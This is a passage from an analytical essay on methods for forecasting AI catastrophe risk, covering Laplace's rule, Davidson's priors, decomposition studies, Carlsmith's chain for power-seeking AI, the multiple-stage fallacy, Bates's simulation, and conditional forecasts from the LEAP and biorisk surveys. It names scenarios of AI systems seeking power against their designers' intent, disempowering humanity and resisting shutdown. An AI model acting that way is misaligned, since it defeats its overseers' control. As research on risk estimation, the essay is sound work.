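| A year since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 | 4 | 24 | 83% |
| The release of a major AI model | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| A transformative technology, with AI as the next | 20 | 1 | 4.5% |
| A widely endorsed alarm, with AI as the next | 26 | 1 | 3.6% |

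None of these is a serious estimate. They use the same formula and the same record of zero catastrophes, yet they range from 3.6% to 90%. A single judgment about the past can also double the figure in the last row. Counting the radon warning as accurate, as one of Gelman's commenters does, makes it (1 + 1)/(26 + 2), or 7.1%.

A change in the definition of a trial matters if it changes the starting date or how fast future trials come relative to past ones. Counting days since 1956 instead of years leaves the first answer at about 25%, because it multiplies past and future trials by the same factor. The count of models gives 90% because it is based on nine times as many future releases as past ones.

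### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The most careful use of Laplace's rule in AI forecasting concerns when a technology will arrive, not how much harm it might do. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked how likely it was that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036, given only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that nobody had succeeded. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

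If each year counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives about a 20% chance of AGI. Davidson rejects this estimate because the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first trial. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that, under this rule, the founders of the field would have had to put a 91% probability on AGI within ten years.

Davidson's alternative leaves four things for the forecaster to choose: the chance of success in the first trial, the date when trials began, the definition of a trial, and a number of "virtual successes" that controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. With one virtual success and a first-trial chance of *f*, the chance of success in the next *m* trials after *n* failures is

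*m* / (1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

Setting *f*, the chance of success on the first trial, to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. When each trial is a calendar year, Davidson prefers 1/300, after considering classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build and technologies that transformed work and society. After 64 years without success, this gives a 16/379, or about 4%, chance of success in the next 16 years. Setting *f* to 1/100 raises the chance to 9%, and 1/1,000 lowers it to 1.5%.

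The estimate also depends on how a trial is defined. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total amount of research done so far, the central estimate rises from 4% to 8%. If it is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system, the estimate is 15%, because Davidson expected computing power to grow quickly. Davidson gives a weight of 30% to each of the three definitions and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, which produces a final estimate of 8%. Other choices that Davidson finds plausible give estimates from 1% to 18%.

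Critics have objected more to the method's assumptions than to its calculations. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on the forum LessWrong argued that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial", let alone its probability, and called the prior "useless". A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* observed that the same prior should work for other ambitious technologies, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. Someone who knew nothing else about those technologies might reasonably give them similar odds, but the comparison does show that the prior contains little information about AI.

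That gap has become more important since 2021. If nobody has yet built AGI by Davidson's definition, the calendar-year version now includes six more failures, which lower its annual chance of success from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. In those six years AI advanced far enough to solve a Millennium Problem, but the model does not account for partial progress. Davidson lists this limitation and presents the result as a starting point to combine with other evidence, so it would be unfair to treat 8% as his final estimate.

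An inside-view forecast differs less from Davidson's estimate than one might expect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares Davidson's work with a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who modelled the computing power needed for AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated a 15% chance by 2036, about twice Davidson's figure for a somewhat different milestone. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though both forecasters relied heavily on judgment for their inputs.

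### Analogies for parts of the problem

A single base rate for the whole catastrophe would be hard to trust even with far more data. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, whose death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern, and extended the pattern up to the whole human population. This gave a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause human extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking that figure seriously because the pattern holds over three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven. A slight downward curve would make the figure a thousand times smaller. The same exercise with deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low number, but it would describe existing systems, not the future ones people worry about.

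Goodwin and Wright argue in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* that focusing on past analogies can distract forecasters from events outside the reference class, and that the choice of analogies may already depend on beliefs about what causes what. In the dispute over AI, someone who chooses past technologies has more or less assumed that AI will remain a tool, while someone who chooses displaced species has assumed that it will act as a rival, so the resulting base rate mostly reflects the assumption. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) go further and argue that no past cases are close enough to use at all.

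Analogies are more useful for narrower questions:

- Davidson's classes of ambitious technologies bear on when AGI might arrive.
- The history of nuclear weapons bears on whether governments can control a dangerous technology while competing over it.
- Flyvbjerg's projects bear on whether developers will finish safety work on budget. The UK guidance for IT projects adds between 10% and 200% to the estimated cost, which is a good reason to doubt a tight plan.
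- Displaced species bear on what happens to the weaker side once a more capable one has conflicting aims.

People with opposite views of AI are more likely to agree on which cases are close analogies for questions like these, and closeness was the factor that mattered in Green and Armstrong's experiment. Some of the answers will also become known long before any catastrophe. The evidence for using the method this way is still indirect, because Green and Armstrong tested it on strikes and takeovers.

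The analogies also leave out how likely a very capable AI system is to have aims that conflict with ours, though the whole estimate may depend on this. Displaced species are informative only if the system does have such aims. Past technologies, such as the steam engine, can't help either because they have no aims.

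## Breaking a catastrophe into steps

Decomposition means splitting a question into parts, estimating each part and recombining the answers. In the most common version for AI risk, the forecaster lists the things that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur, estimates the probability of each and multiplies these probabilities. The method is appealing because people may be able to judge the steps even if they don't know how to judge the whole.

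### Where decomposition has helped

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested the method on quantities they could look up. They randomly assigned 280 people either to estimate a quantity directly or to estimate parts that multiply to give it. They scored each answer by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so 1 is perfect and 10 is a tenfold error. The table shows six of their ten problems.

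| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Error, direct | Error, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat production, bushels per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

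Decomposition improved the estimates for five of the six problems with answers in the millions or billions. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain as roughly 20-fold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. The median error on those six problems fell from about 27-fold to about 8-fold, a smaller but still large improvement. Decomposition made the estimates worse for three of the four problems with small answers.

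Their explanation is that people have little feel for huge numbers, and a good breakdown replaces those numbers with familiar ones. This worked for wheat, where people agreed more about the parts than about the total. It failed for Argentine immigrants, where people disagreed about each part as much as about the total. Their estimates of the US population, for example, were typically off by a factor of two. Errors in the same direction compound, so multiplying two parts that are each 20% too high gives a total 44% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later review by MacGregor, recommends the method only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole.

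It is unclear whether AI catastrophe meets that condition, because the whole is hard to estimate but so are some of the parts, such as whether developers will be able to control systems that don't exist yet. Decomposition might help most with very small risks. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to overestimate numbers like one in 10 million, and a chain of steps can replace such a number with ordinary percentages. But they didn't test this. The smallest answer in their experiment was 3.71, the circumference of a half-dollar coin in inches.

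The results for probabilities are weaker. In *Divide and conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked people for probability distributions over almanac quantities. Some judged each quantity directly, some judged parts chosen by the experimenters, and some chose their own parts. Neither kind of decomposition significantly improved accuracy or calibration, though direct estimates tended to be too low and decomposed estimates too high. Connolly and Dean asked programming students to estimate how long a project would take them. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of the students' distributions, and splitting the project into subtasks did not help.

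A more encouraging result comes from *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. To judge whether *A* was true, they considered a related event *B* and gave the probability of *A* both with and without it:

P(*A*) = P(*B*) × P(*A* | *B*) + P(not *B*) × P(*A* | not *B*)

P(*A* | *B*) means the probability of *A* given *B*. The combined answers were more accurate than direct ones, and more consistent when the students took the questionnaire again. But this formula adds the probabilities of two routes to *A*, while the usual argument about AI multiplies the probabilities of steps along one route. The experiment is therefore better evidence for thinking conditionally than for estimating risk through a long chain of necessary steps.

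### Missing branches and extra detail

Engineers often break down a failure with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts everything that could go wrong into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012) reports an experiment, first published in 1978, that used a tree for a car that fails to start. As *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes it, some students saw six named causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems". Others saw a tree with three of the six removed. Both groups divided 100 failures among the branches they saw.

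Students with the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other" and another 39% under three causes that one of the shorter trees left out. Students who saw that shorter tree should therefore have put about 47% under "other". They put only twice the original 7.8% there and assigned most of the missing failures to the causes they could see, even though the instructions had warned them that the list was probably incomplete. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did almost as badly. In a second study, people with a shortened tree also thought that a car was less likely to fail to start.

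Russo and Kolzow tested several explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) and concluded that the main problem is that people give too little weight to causes they don't think of. This is worrying for AI risk because forecasters have seen none of the ways an AI catastrophe could happen, whereas mechanics have seen most of the ways a car can fail.

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem when they estimated the chance of a reactor core melting. According to Slovic and colleagues, official reviewers of the 1975 US Reactor Safety Study were "certain" that it had understated its margins of error, but could not say by how much. The engineers had failure data for many valves and pumps, far more data than anyone has for the steps to an AI catastrophe.

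Extra detail can also push an estimate up. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, *s*, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of *A* over its alternative *B* is

*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

Splitting *A* into named parts tends to increase its total support, because the names remind people of possibilities or make them more vivid. Suppose "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" has 19, for a judged probability of 5%. If listing takeover, engineered pandemics and automated war raises the support for catastrophe to 2.5, the probability becomes 2.5/21.5, or 12%. If instead listing the ways things could turn out fine doubles the support for "no catastrophe" to 38, the probability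 falls to 1/39, or 2.6%. These numbers are invented, but Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed both effects. The fault-tree experiment also found that people judged a cause more important when it appeared as two branches instead of one.

This suggests that the two common ways of breaking up AI risk should bias estimates in opposite directions. A list of disaster scenarios should raise them by adding detail to the catastrophe, while a chain of necessary steps should lower them by drawing attention to every point at which the catastrophe could fail to happen. The effect of a chain is inferred from the theory, but the effect of scenarios fits the survey by Grace and colleagues, where respondents gave higher answers when the question named loss of control as the cause.

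### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published the most widely discussed chain of steps in a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways their designers did not intend. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. Carlsmith gave each step a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

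| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
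| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Small changes to the probability of each step can greatly change the final estimate if they all go in the same direction. Raising each of six probabilities by a tenth multiplies their product by 1.1⁶, or about 1.8. Carlsmith's last probability can't rise by that much without exceeding 100%, so capping it there raises his estimate to 8.7% instead of 9.1%. Adding ten percentage points to every step, again capping the last at 100%, gives 12.7%, about eight times the 1.6% that results from subtracting ten points. Yet few people could defend choosing 40% over 50% for the chance that a problem nobody has faced turns out to be very hard.

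By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to above 10%, but he did not publish new probabilities for the six steps. The first step looks more likely now than it did in 2021. Treating it as certain and keeping his other five probabilities gives an overall estimate of 7.9%.

His reviewers disagreed far more. The philosopher David Thorstad put the overall probability at 0.00002%, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI takeover, put it above 77%. These estimates differ by a factor of almost four million, but multiplying the steps together magnifies smaller disagreements about each one. Six equal steps of about 8% would produce Thorstad's figure, and six of about 96% would produce Soares's, so a roughly twelvefold difference at every step is enough to produce the gap.

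### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, thinks that chains like this systematically give probabilities that are too low. He calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In one of his examples, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver split Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

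One miss proves little, but Yudkowsky gives three reasons to expect trouble. The first is insufficient conditioning. The correct formula for several events all happening is the chain rule:

P(*A*₁ and *A*₂ and … and *A*ₙ) = P(*A*₁) × P(*A*₂ | *A*₁) × … × P(*A*ₙ | *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ₋₁)

Each probability after the first should assume that the earlier steps have already happened. If Trump had survived three stages, he would have been a much stronger candidate than he was when Silver assessed him in August 2015. If the first stage had a 50% chance and each of the five later ones had an 80% chance given the earlier successes, the overall chance would have been 16%.

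A similar mistake in a forecast about AI could be just as large. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to control, and that each of three steps towards catastrophe has an 80% chance of happening if control is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step then has a 45% chance overall, and treating the steps as independent gives 0.45³, or 9%, for all three. The correct figure is the average of 0.8³ and 0.1³, which is 26%. The chain rule gives the same answer when each step's probability takes the earlier steps into account. The first step is evidence that control is hard, so it raises the second step's probability from 45% to 72%, and the first two together raise the third's to 79%.

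An early step can also make a later one less likely. For example, a trillion-dollar disaster might frighten governments into shutting down dangerous systems. If two steps each have a 50% chance overall, but the second has only a 30% chance once the first has happened, the chance of both is 15%, not the 25% found by multiplying the overall chances. Failing to condition each step on the earlier ones is therefore a mistake that can make the estimate either too high or too low.

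Yudkowsky's second reason is that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with a 99% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The chance that all ten happen is 90%, but a forecaster who gives each step only 90% will arrive at 35%. With twenty steps, the true figure is 82% and the forecaster's is 12%, so anyone who wants a low estimate can get one by dividing the scenario into more steps.

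Third, a chain describes only one route. Carlsmith's fourth step is about systems in use, so it excludes a system that escapes from a laboratory before release. His argument also leaves out people who deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe, and everything after 2070. If these routes together added an independent 3% risk, the total would rise from 5.1% to 8%. This is the fault-tree problem again, but worse, because a chain has no branch for "other". Carlsmith's 5% is an estimate for one kind of catastrophe, and readers who treat it as his estimate of all AI risk will underestimate how high he thinks the total is.

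Defenders of decomposition can reply that direct estimates have the opposite bias. Goodwin and Wright give the example of a machine with 100 parts, each with a 90% chance of working throughout some period. People may anchor on the 90% when they estimate the chance that the whole machine will work, which is about 0.003% if the parts fail independently. A vivid story of an AI takeover could have a similar effect, since it contains many steps that each sound plausible. Writing the steps down at least makes people notice how many there are.

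A second reply is that the chain rule is exact, so the fallacy lies in the inputs. This is true, but the inputs come from people who find conditional probabilities difficult. The choice of which outcome to break into steps can also matter more than the arithmetic. Suppose six things must all happen for a catastrophe, and each has an 80% chance given the others before it. The catastrophe then has a 26% chance. If six things must instead all go right for humanity to be safe, again with 80% each, safety has a 26% chance and catastrophe 74%. Soares argues for the second picture, in which survival requires many things to go right. Goodwin and Wright warn that a decomposition can build in false assumptions about what causes what, and choosing the wrong picture would do this. One check is to estimate the risk both ways and investigate any large gap.

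### Bates's simulation

Carlsmith multiplied six single numbers, although he was uncertain about all of them. In 2022 Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, tried to include that uncertainty and estimated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, assuming that someone builds human-level AI. Bates surveyed 42 readers of blogs and forums that often discuss AI risk, using questions based on Carlsmith's steps. A computer then picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each step, and multiplied the answers together, repeating this process 5,000 times.

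About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world. This reasoning is partly right. One low probability makes the whole product low, and a high one can't offset it, because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged. Products of uncertain probabilities therefore tend to cluster near zero, with a long tail of high values.

But the probability of the event is the arithmetic mean of such a distribution, not its most common value. For example, if 80 of 100 houses have sound wiring and a 1% chance of fire each year, and the other 20 have faulty wiring and a 50% chance, an insurer should expect 0.8 fires a year from the first group and 10 from the second. An owner who doesn't know which kind of house they have faces a 10.8% risk, even though the most common risk is 1%. The probability has to be the mean because it is the sum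 of the event's probabilities in each possible situation, weighted by how likely each situation is.

Bates's 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, rather than the arithmetic mean or the most common value. For the houses, this method gives 2.5%, and an insurer who based premiums on that figure would collect too little to cover its claims. The simulation has the same problem. In 7.6% of the runs, the risk was above 35%. If the runs represent situations we might really be in, those alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the probability of catastrophe, so the total can't be 1.6%.

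The arithmetic mean of Bates's simulated risks was 9.65%. It can be calculated without the simulation, because when the inputs are drawn independently, the mean of their product is the product of their means. Simulating the uncertainty shows how widely the risk might vary, but it does not lower the probability.

Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. It works better there because the average number of civilisations doesn't show how likely it is that there are none. If there is a 10% chance of a million civilisations and a 90% chance of none, the average is 100,000, even though there are probably none. For a catastrophe, the quantity being averaged is already a probability, so its average over possible situations is the chance that the catastrophe happens.

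A second problem with drawing each step from a different person is that it assumes someone who is right about one step is no more likely to be right about the next. Suppose an optimist gives 20% at each of six steps and a pessimist gives 90%. Their overall risks are 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of 2.8%, because most of the mixed chains contain several of the optimist's low numbers. Bates acknowledged that the method is very fragile if the steps are correlated and, in response to comments, calculated the result with each person's answers kept together.

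| How the answers are combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each step from a randomly chosen person | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each person's six answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

All four numbers come from the same survey. Most of the "dissolving" comes from the choice of average in the last step of the calculation, which changes the result by a factor of six or more. Mixing the answers lowers it by a factor of less than two. The headline figure also depends on a few extreme respondents. When Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

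The geometric mean is easier to defend if the spread represents people's opinions rather than possible states of the world, because it is one of several reasonable formulas for combining forecasts. But each simulated risk is then a mixture of different people's views, so we can't conclude that we probably live in a low-risk world just because half the simulated risks are below 3%.

Survey respondents estimated the overall risk directly as well as step by step, and the two results were close. This is mild evidence against a large multiple-stage bias in this group, though respondents may have adjusted their direct estimate to match the six answers they had just given. The 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert agreed fairly well with everyone else on most steps. The exception was whether an AI already seeking power would go on to disempower humanity, which they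 put at about three in four, compared with about even odds for the full group.

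## Conditional forecasts and risk models

Forecasters can also use conditional probabilities without a chain of necessary steps. They can pick a single earlier event, such as AI reaching a certain level of ability by 2030, and estimate how likely the catastrophe would be with and without it. When the deadline passes, everyone will know which estimate applies.

The two conditional estimates have to be consistent with the forecaster's overall estimate. Let *U* be the catastrophe and *c* the nearer event. By the law of total probability, P(*U*) is the average of P(*U* | *c*) and P(*U* | not *c*), weighted by the chances that *c* does and doesn't happen. If the event would raise the estimate, its absence must lower it. The formula also implies that P(*U* | *c*) can't exceed P(*U*) / P(*c*). Someone who gives the nearer event a 50% chance can therefore at most double their estimate when it happens,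 and could raise it by a larger factor only if they had thought the event less likely.

This lets researchers check part of the forecast early. In 2031 they will be able to score predictions about 2030, but P(*U* | *c*) will still be a claim about 2100. Even a forecaster who predicted every nearer event correctly could be wrong about how those events affect the probability of the catastrophe.

### Conditional trees

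In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find the events that would most change people's estimates of AI extinction risk, since most nearer events would barely change them. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asked for an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and would greatly change the estimate, and repeated the exercise for later dates. The answers form a conditional tree, which branches at each event and gives an extinction risk at the end of each path. A separate team turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions with precise resolution criteria.

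To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated each one's value of information, which is how far the answer should move a person's estimate on average:

VOI = P(*c*) × D(P(*U* | *c*), P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × D(P(*U* | not *c*), P(*U*))

D measures the distance between a new probability *q* and an old one *p*:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

They then divided each value by the maximum possible value, that of learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction. The resulting score is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that a question's answer should remove on average.

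One superforecaster estimated a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut many people out of things like bank accounts, elections or housing by 2030, and said this would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Half of that person's total risk therefore comes from scenarios in which the event happens (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), and the question scores 25%. A question about an event that had a 40% chance and doubled the same 0.1% risk would score about 4%.

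Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, then about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts answered random selections from the shortlist. The table gives the average scores for some of the questions, including two from forecasting platforms.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk | 6.34% | not asked |
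| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of assets, elections, housing or similar | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both generally capable and apparently aligned with human aims | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI matches human intelligence before 2040 (platform) | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI passes a particular Turing test before 2030 (platform) | 0.27% | 0.15% |

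In the superforecasters' ratings, the new questions about 2030 scored nine times as high on average as popular platform questions about the same period. The new questions about later dates scored eleven times as high, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the platforms weren't trying to find informative questions, so the new questions' higher scores are unsurprising. The top score for 2030 also depends heavily on the superforecaster in the example above. The other seven would not have changed their estimates on average.

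The experts' average initial estimate of extinction risk was 17%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. The two groups also interpreted some events differently. If no capable and aligned system existed by 2070, the experts would become more worried, while the superforecasters would become slightly less worried, perhaps because they would conclude that nobody had built a generally capable system. That outcome could therefore widen the gap between the two groups.

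It is also discouraging that the experts expected to learn little by 2030. Based on their forecasts, questions about 2030 scored 0.63% on average, compared with 5.9% for those about later dates.

Many forecasters struggled to give coherent conditional forecasts. At first their answers often implied that extinction following a nearer event was more likely than extinction overall. The estimates were also unstable. In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters worked through all 16 combinations of four events, and their average extinction risk was 0.94%, almost four times the figure from July 2023. Two people caused the whole increase, one by moving from 1% to 4.2%. They may have been reacting to news about AI, or they may have changed their minds because of the exercise itself.

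### LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, used a much simpler condition, the speed of AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, also included superforecasters and members of the public. In the institute's slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

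The table shows the median expert's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years. The last column gives the probability of rapid progress that would make the other three figures consistent if slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No condition | Implied chance of rapid progress |
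|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 25% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 38% |

If a single coherent forecaster had made these estimates, all three numbers in the last column would be the same, because the chance of rapid progress by 2030 doesn't depend on the deadline for a catastrophe. The first two rows agree well. The third doesn't, but this is weak evidence of incoherence. Each median may come from a different expert, so the medians can be inconsistent with the law of total probability even if every expert's own forecasts are consistent with it. Rounding also matters, since an unconditional forecast of 4% for 2100 would have given 25% in the last column. Experts may also have been considering scenarios in which progress is between slow and rapid.

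Another LEAP question produced a similar number. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say that the rapid scenario best matched the state of AI in 2030. This is a forecast of how the panel will vote, not the probability of the scenario. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute reworded its report after a reader objected to an earlier description of the result.

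Conditional forecasts let readers replace the panel's view of AI progress with their own. Someone who accepts the conditional estimates but gives rapid progress a 70% chance would put the risk at 3.8% by 2050 and 7.6% by 2100. There is some reason to go above the panel's implied 25% chance of rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2040, and AI solved one in 2026.

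Even someone certain of rapid progress would get a risk of only 5% by 2050 from the median expert's figures. Faster timelines alone therefore can't explain Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Hubinger must also think very capable AI is more dangerous than the median expert does.

The five-fold gap between the scenarios for 2050 and 2100 could come from something other than speed itself, such as more reckless competition in a world with rapid progress. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

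The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100. The institute divided each expert's estimate of AI risk by their estimate of total risk. The median ratio was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

Some other questions in Wave 9 could serve as nearer events. The most obvious is the smaller harm event described earlier. The median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. The experts and superforecasters think that if it happens at all, there is an even chance it happens by 2035, which implies a probability of about 31% for the experts. They most often named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as the causes.

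On these figures, a harm event should not change the estimate of catastrophe very much, even though it would attract enormous attention. Practically any AI catastrophe would also count as a harm event, so learning only that one had happened by 2050 would raise the median expert's estimate from 2% to 3.2% (2/62). Learning what kind of event it was, such as a software error or a system resisting shutdown, could change the estimate much more.

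The panel's other forecasts concern institutions and crime:

- **Restrictions.** The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This did not count, because Anthropic had already released them. A question can easily miss the kind of event its writers had in mind.
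- **Democracy.** With rapid progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without that condition, the median expert expected little change.
- **Cybercrime.** Victims reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected $31 billion in 2026 with rapid progress and $25 billion with slow progress, rising to $70 billion and $46 billion in 2031.

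The FBI's figure for 2026 will be one of the first results, but it will be a very noisy sign of how fast AI is progressing and an even noisier one of catastrophe risk.

### When the condition comes true

One of the conditions in a survey about biological risk came true within months. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME article reposted by Wish Pittsburgh. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%.

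The participants then considered 13 capabilities that language models might have in early 2026. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if models could do this. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the study, reports that the median respondent did not expect models to do this until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio compared models with virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached this level by April 2025. AI had probably also gained another of the 13 capabilities, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

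Taken literally, the survey now implies an annual risk of 1.5%. A five-fold increase is coherent as long as the experts had given the result less than a 20% chance by early 2026, and their expected dates suggest that they had. The result may have come early because AI advanced faster than the experts expected, or because the test was easier than they thought to pass without the practical skills they associated with it. In the second case, 1.5% is too high, because the experts gave that number with a more capable system in mind.

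A randomised trial described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) offers some evidence for the second explanation. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed. In the internet group, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the AI group, a difference well within chance.

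Before seeing the results, 77 superforecasters and experts predicted success rates of 12% and 27% at the median. Virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. So forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a virology test, then overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory.

The trial also provides a rare check on how people change their estimates in response to a result, because 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning it. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty didn't change their estimates, and nine raised them. The change was small given that the success rate was one fifth of what they had predicted, but it may be reasonable, since the models available in 2028 will be much better than those in the trial.

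Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the results of a repeat trial with newer models would change their estimates. The median forecaster put the risk of an outbreak at 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. If someone repeats the trial, researchers can check whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would.

Conditional forecasts can also help governments choose between policies. In the earlier biorisk survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The figure fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. These figures are still guesses about how well the measures would work, but they give a government something more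 specific to debate than an estimate of total risk.

### Linking capability tests to harm

In the biorisk survey, experts had to get from a test score to an epidemic in a single jump. Quantitative risk models divide that jump into parts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the main kinds of attack.
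2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does.
3. Estimate these factors for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as scores on a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if AI reached a given score.
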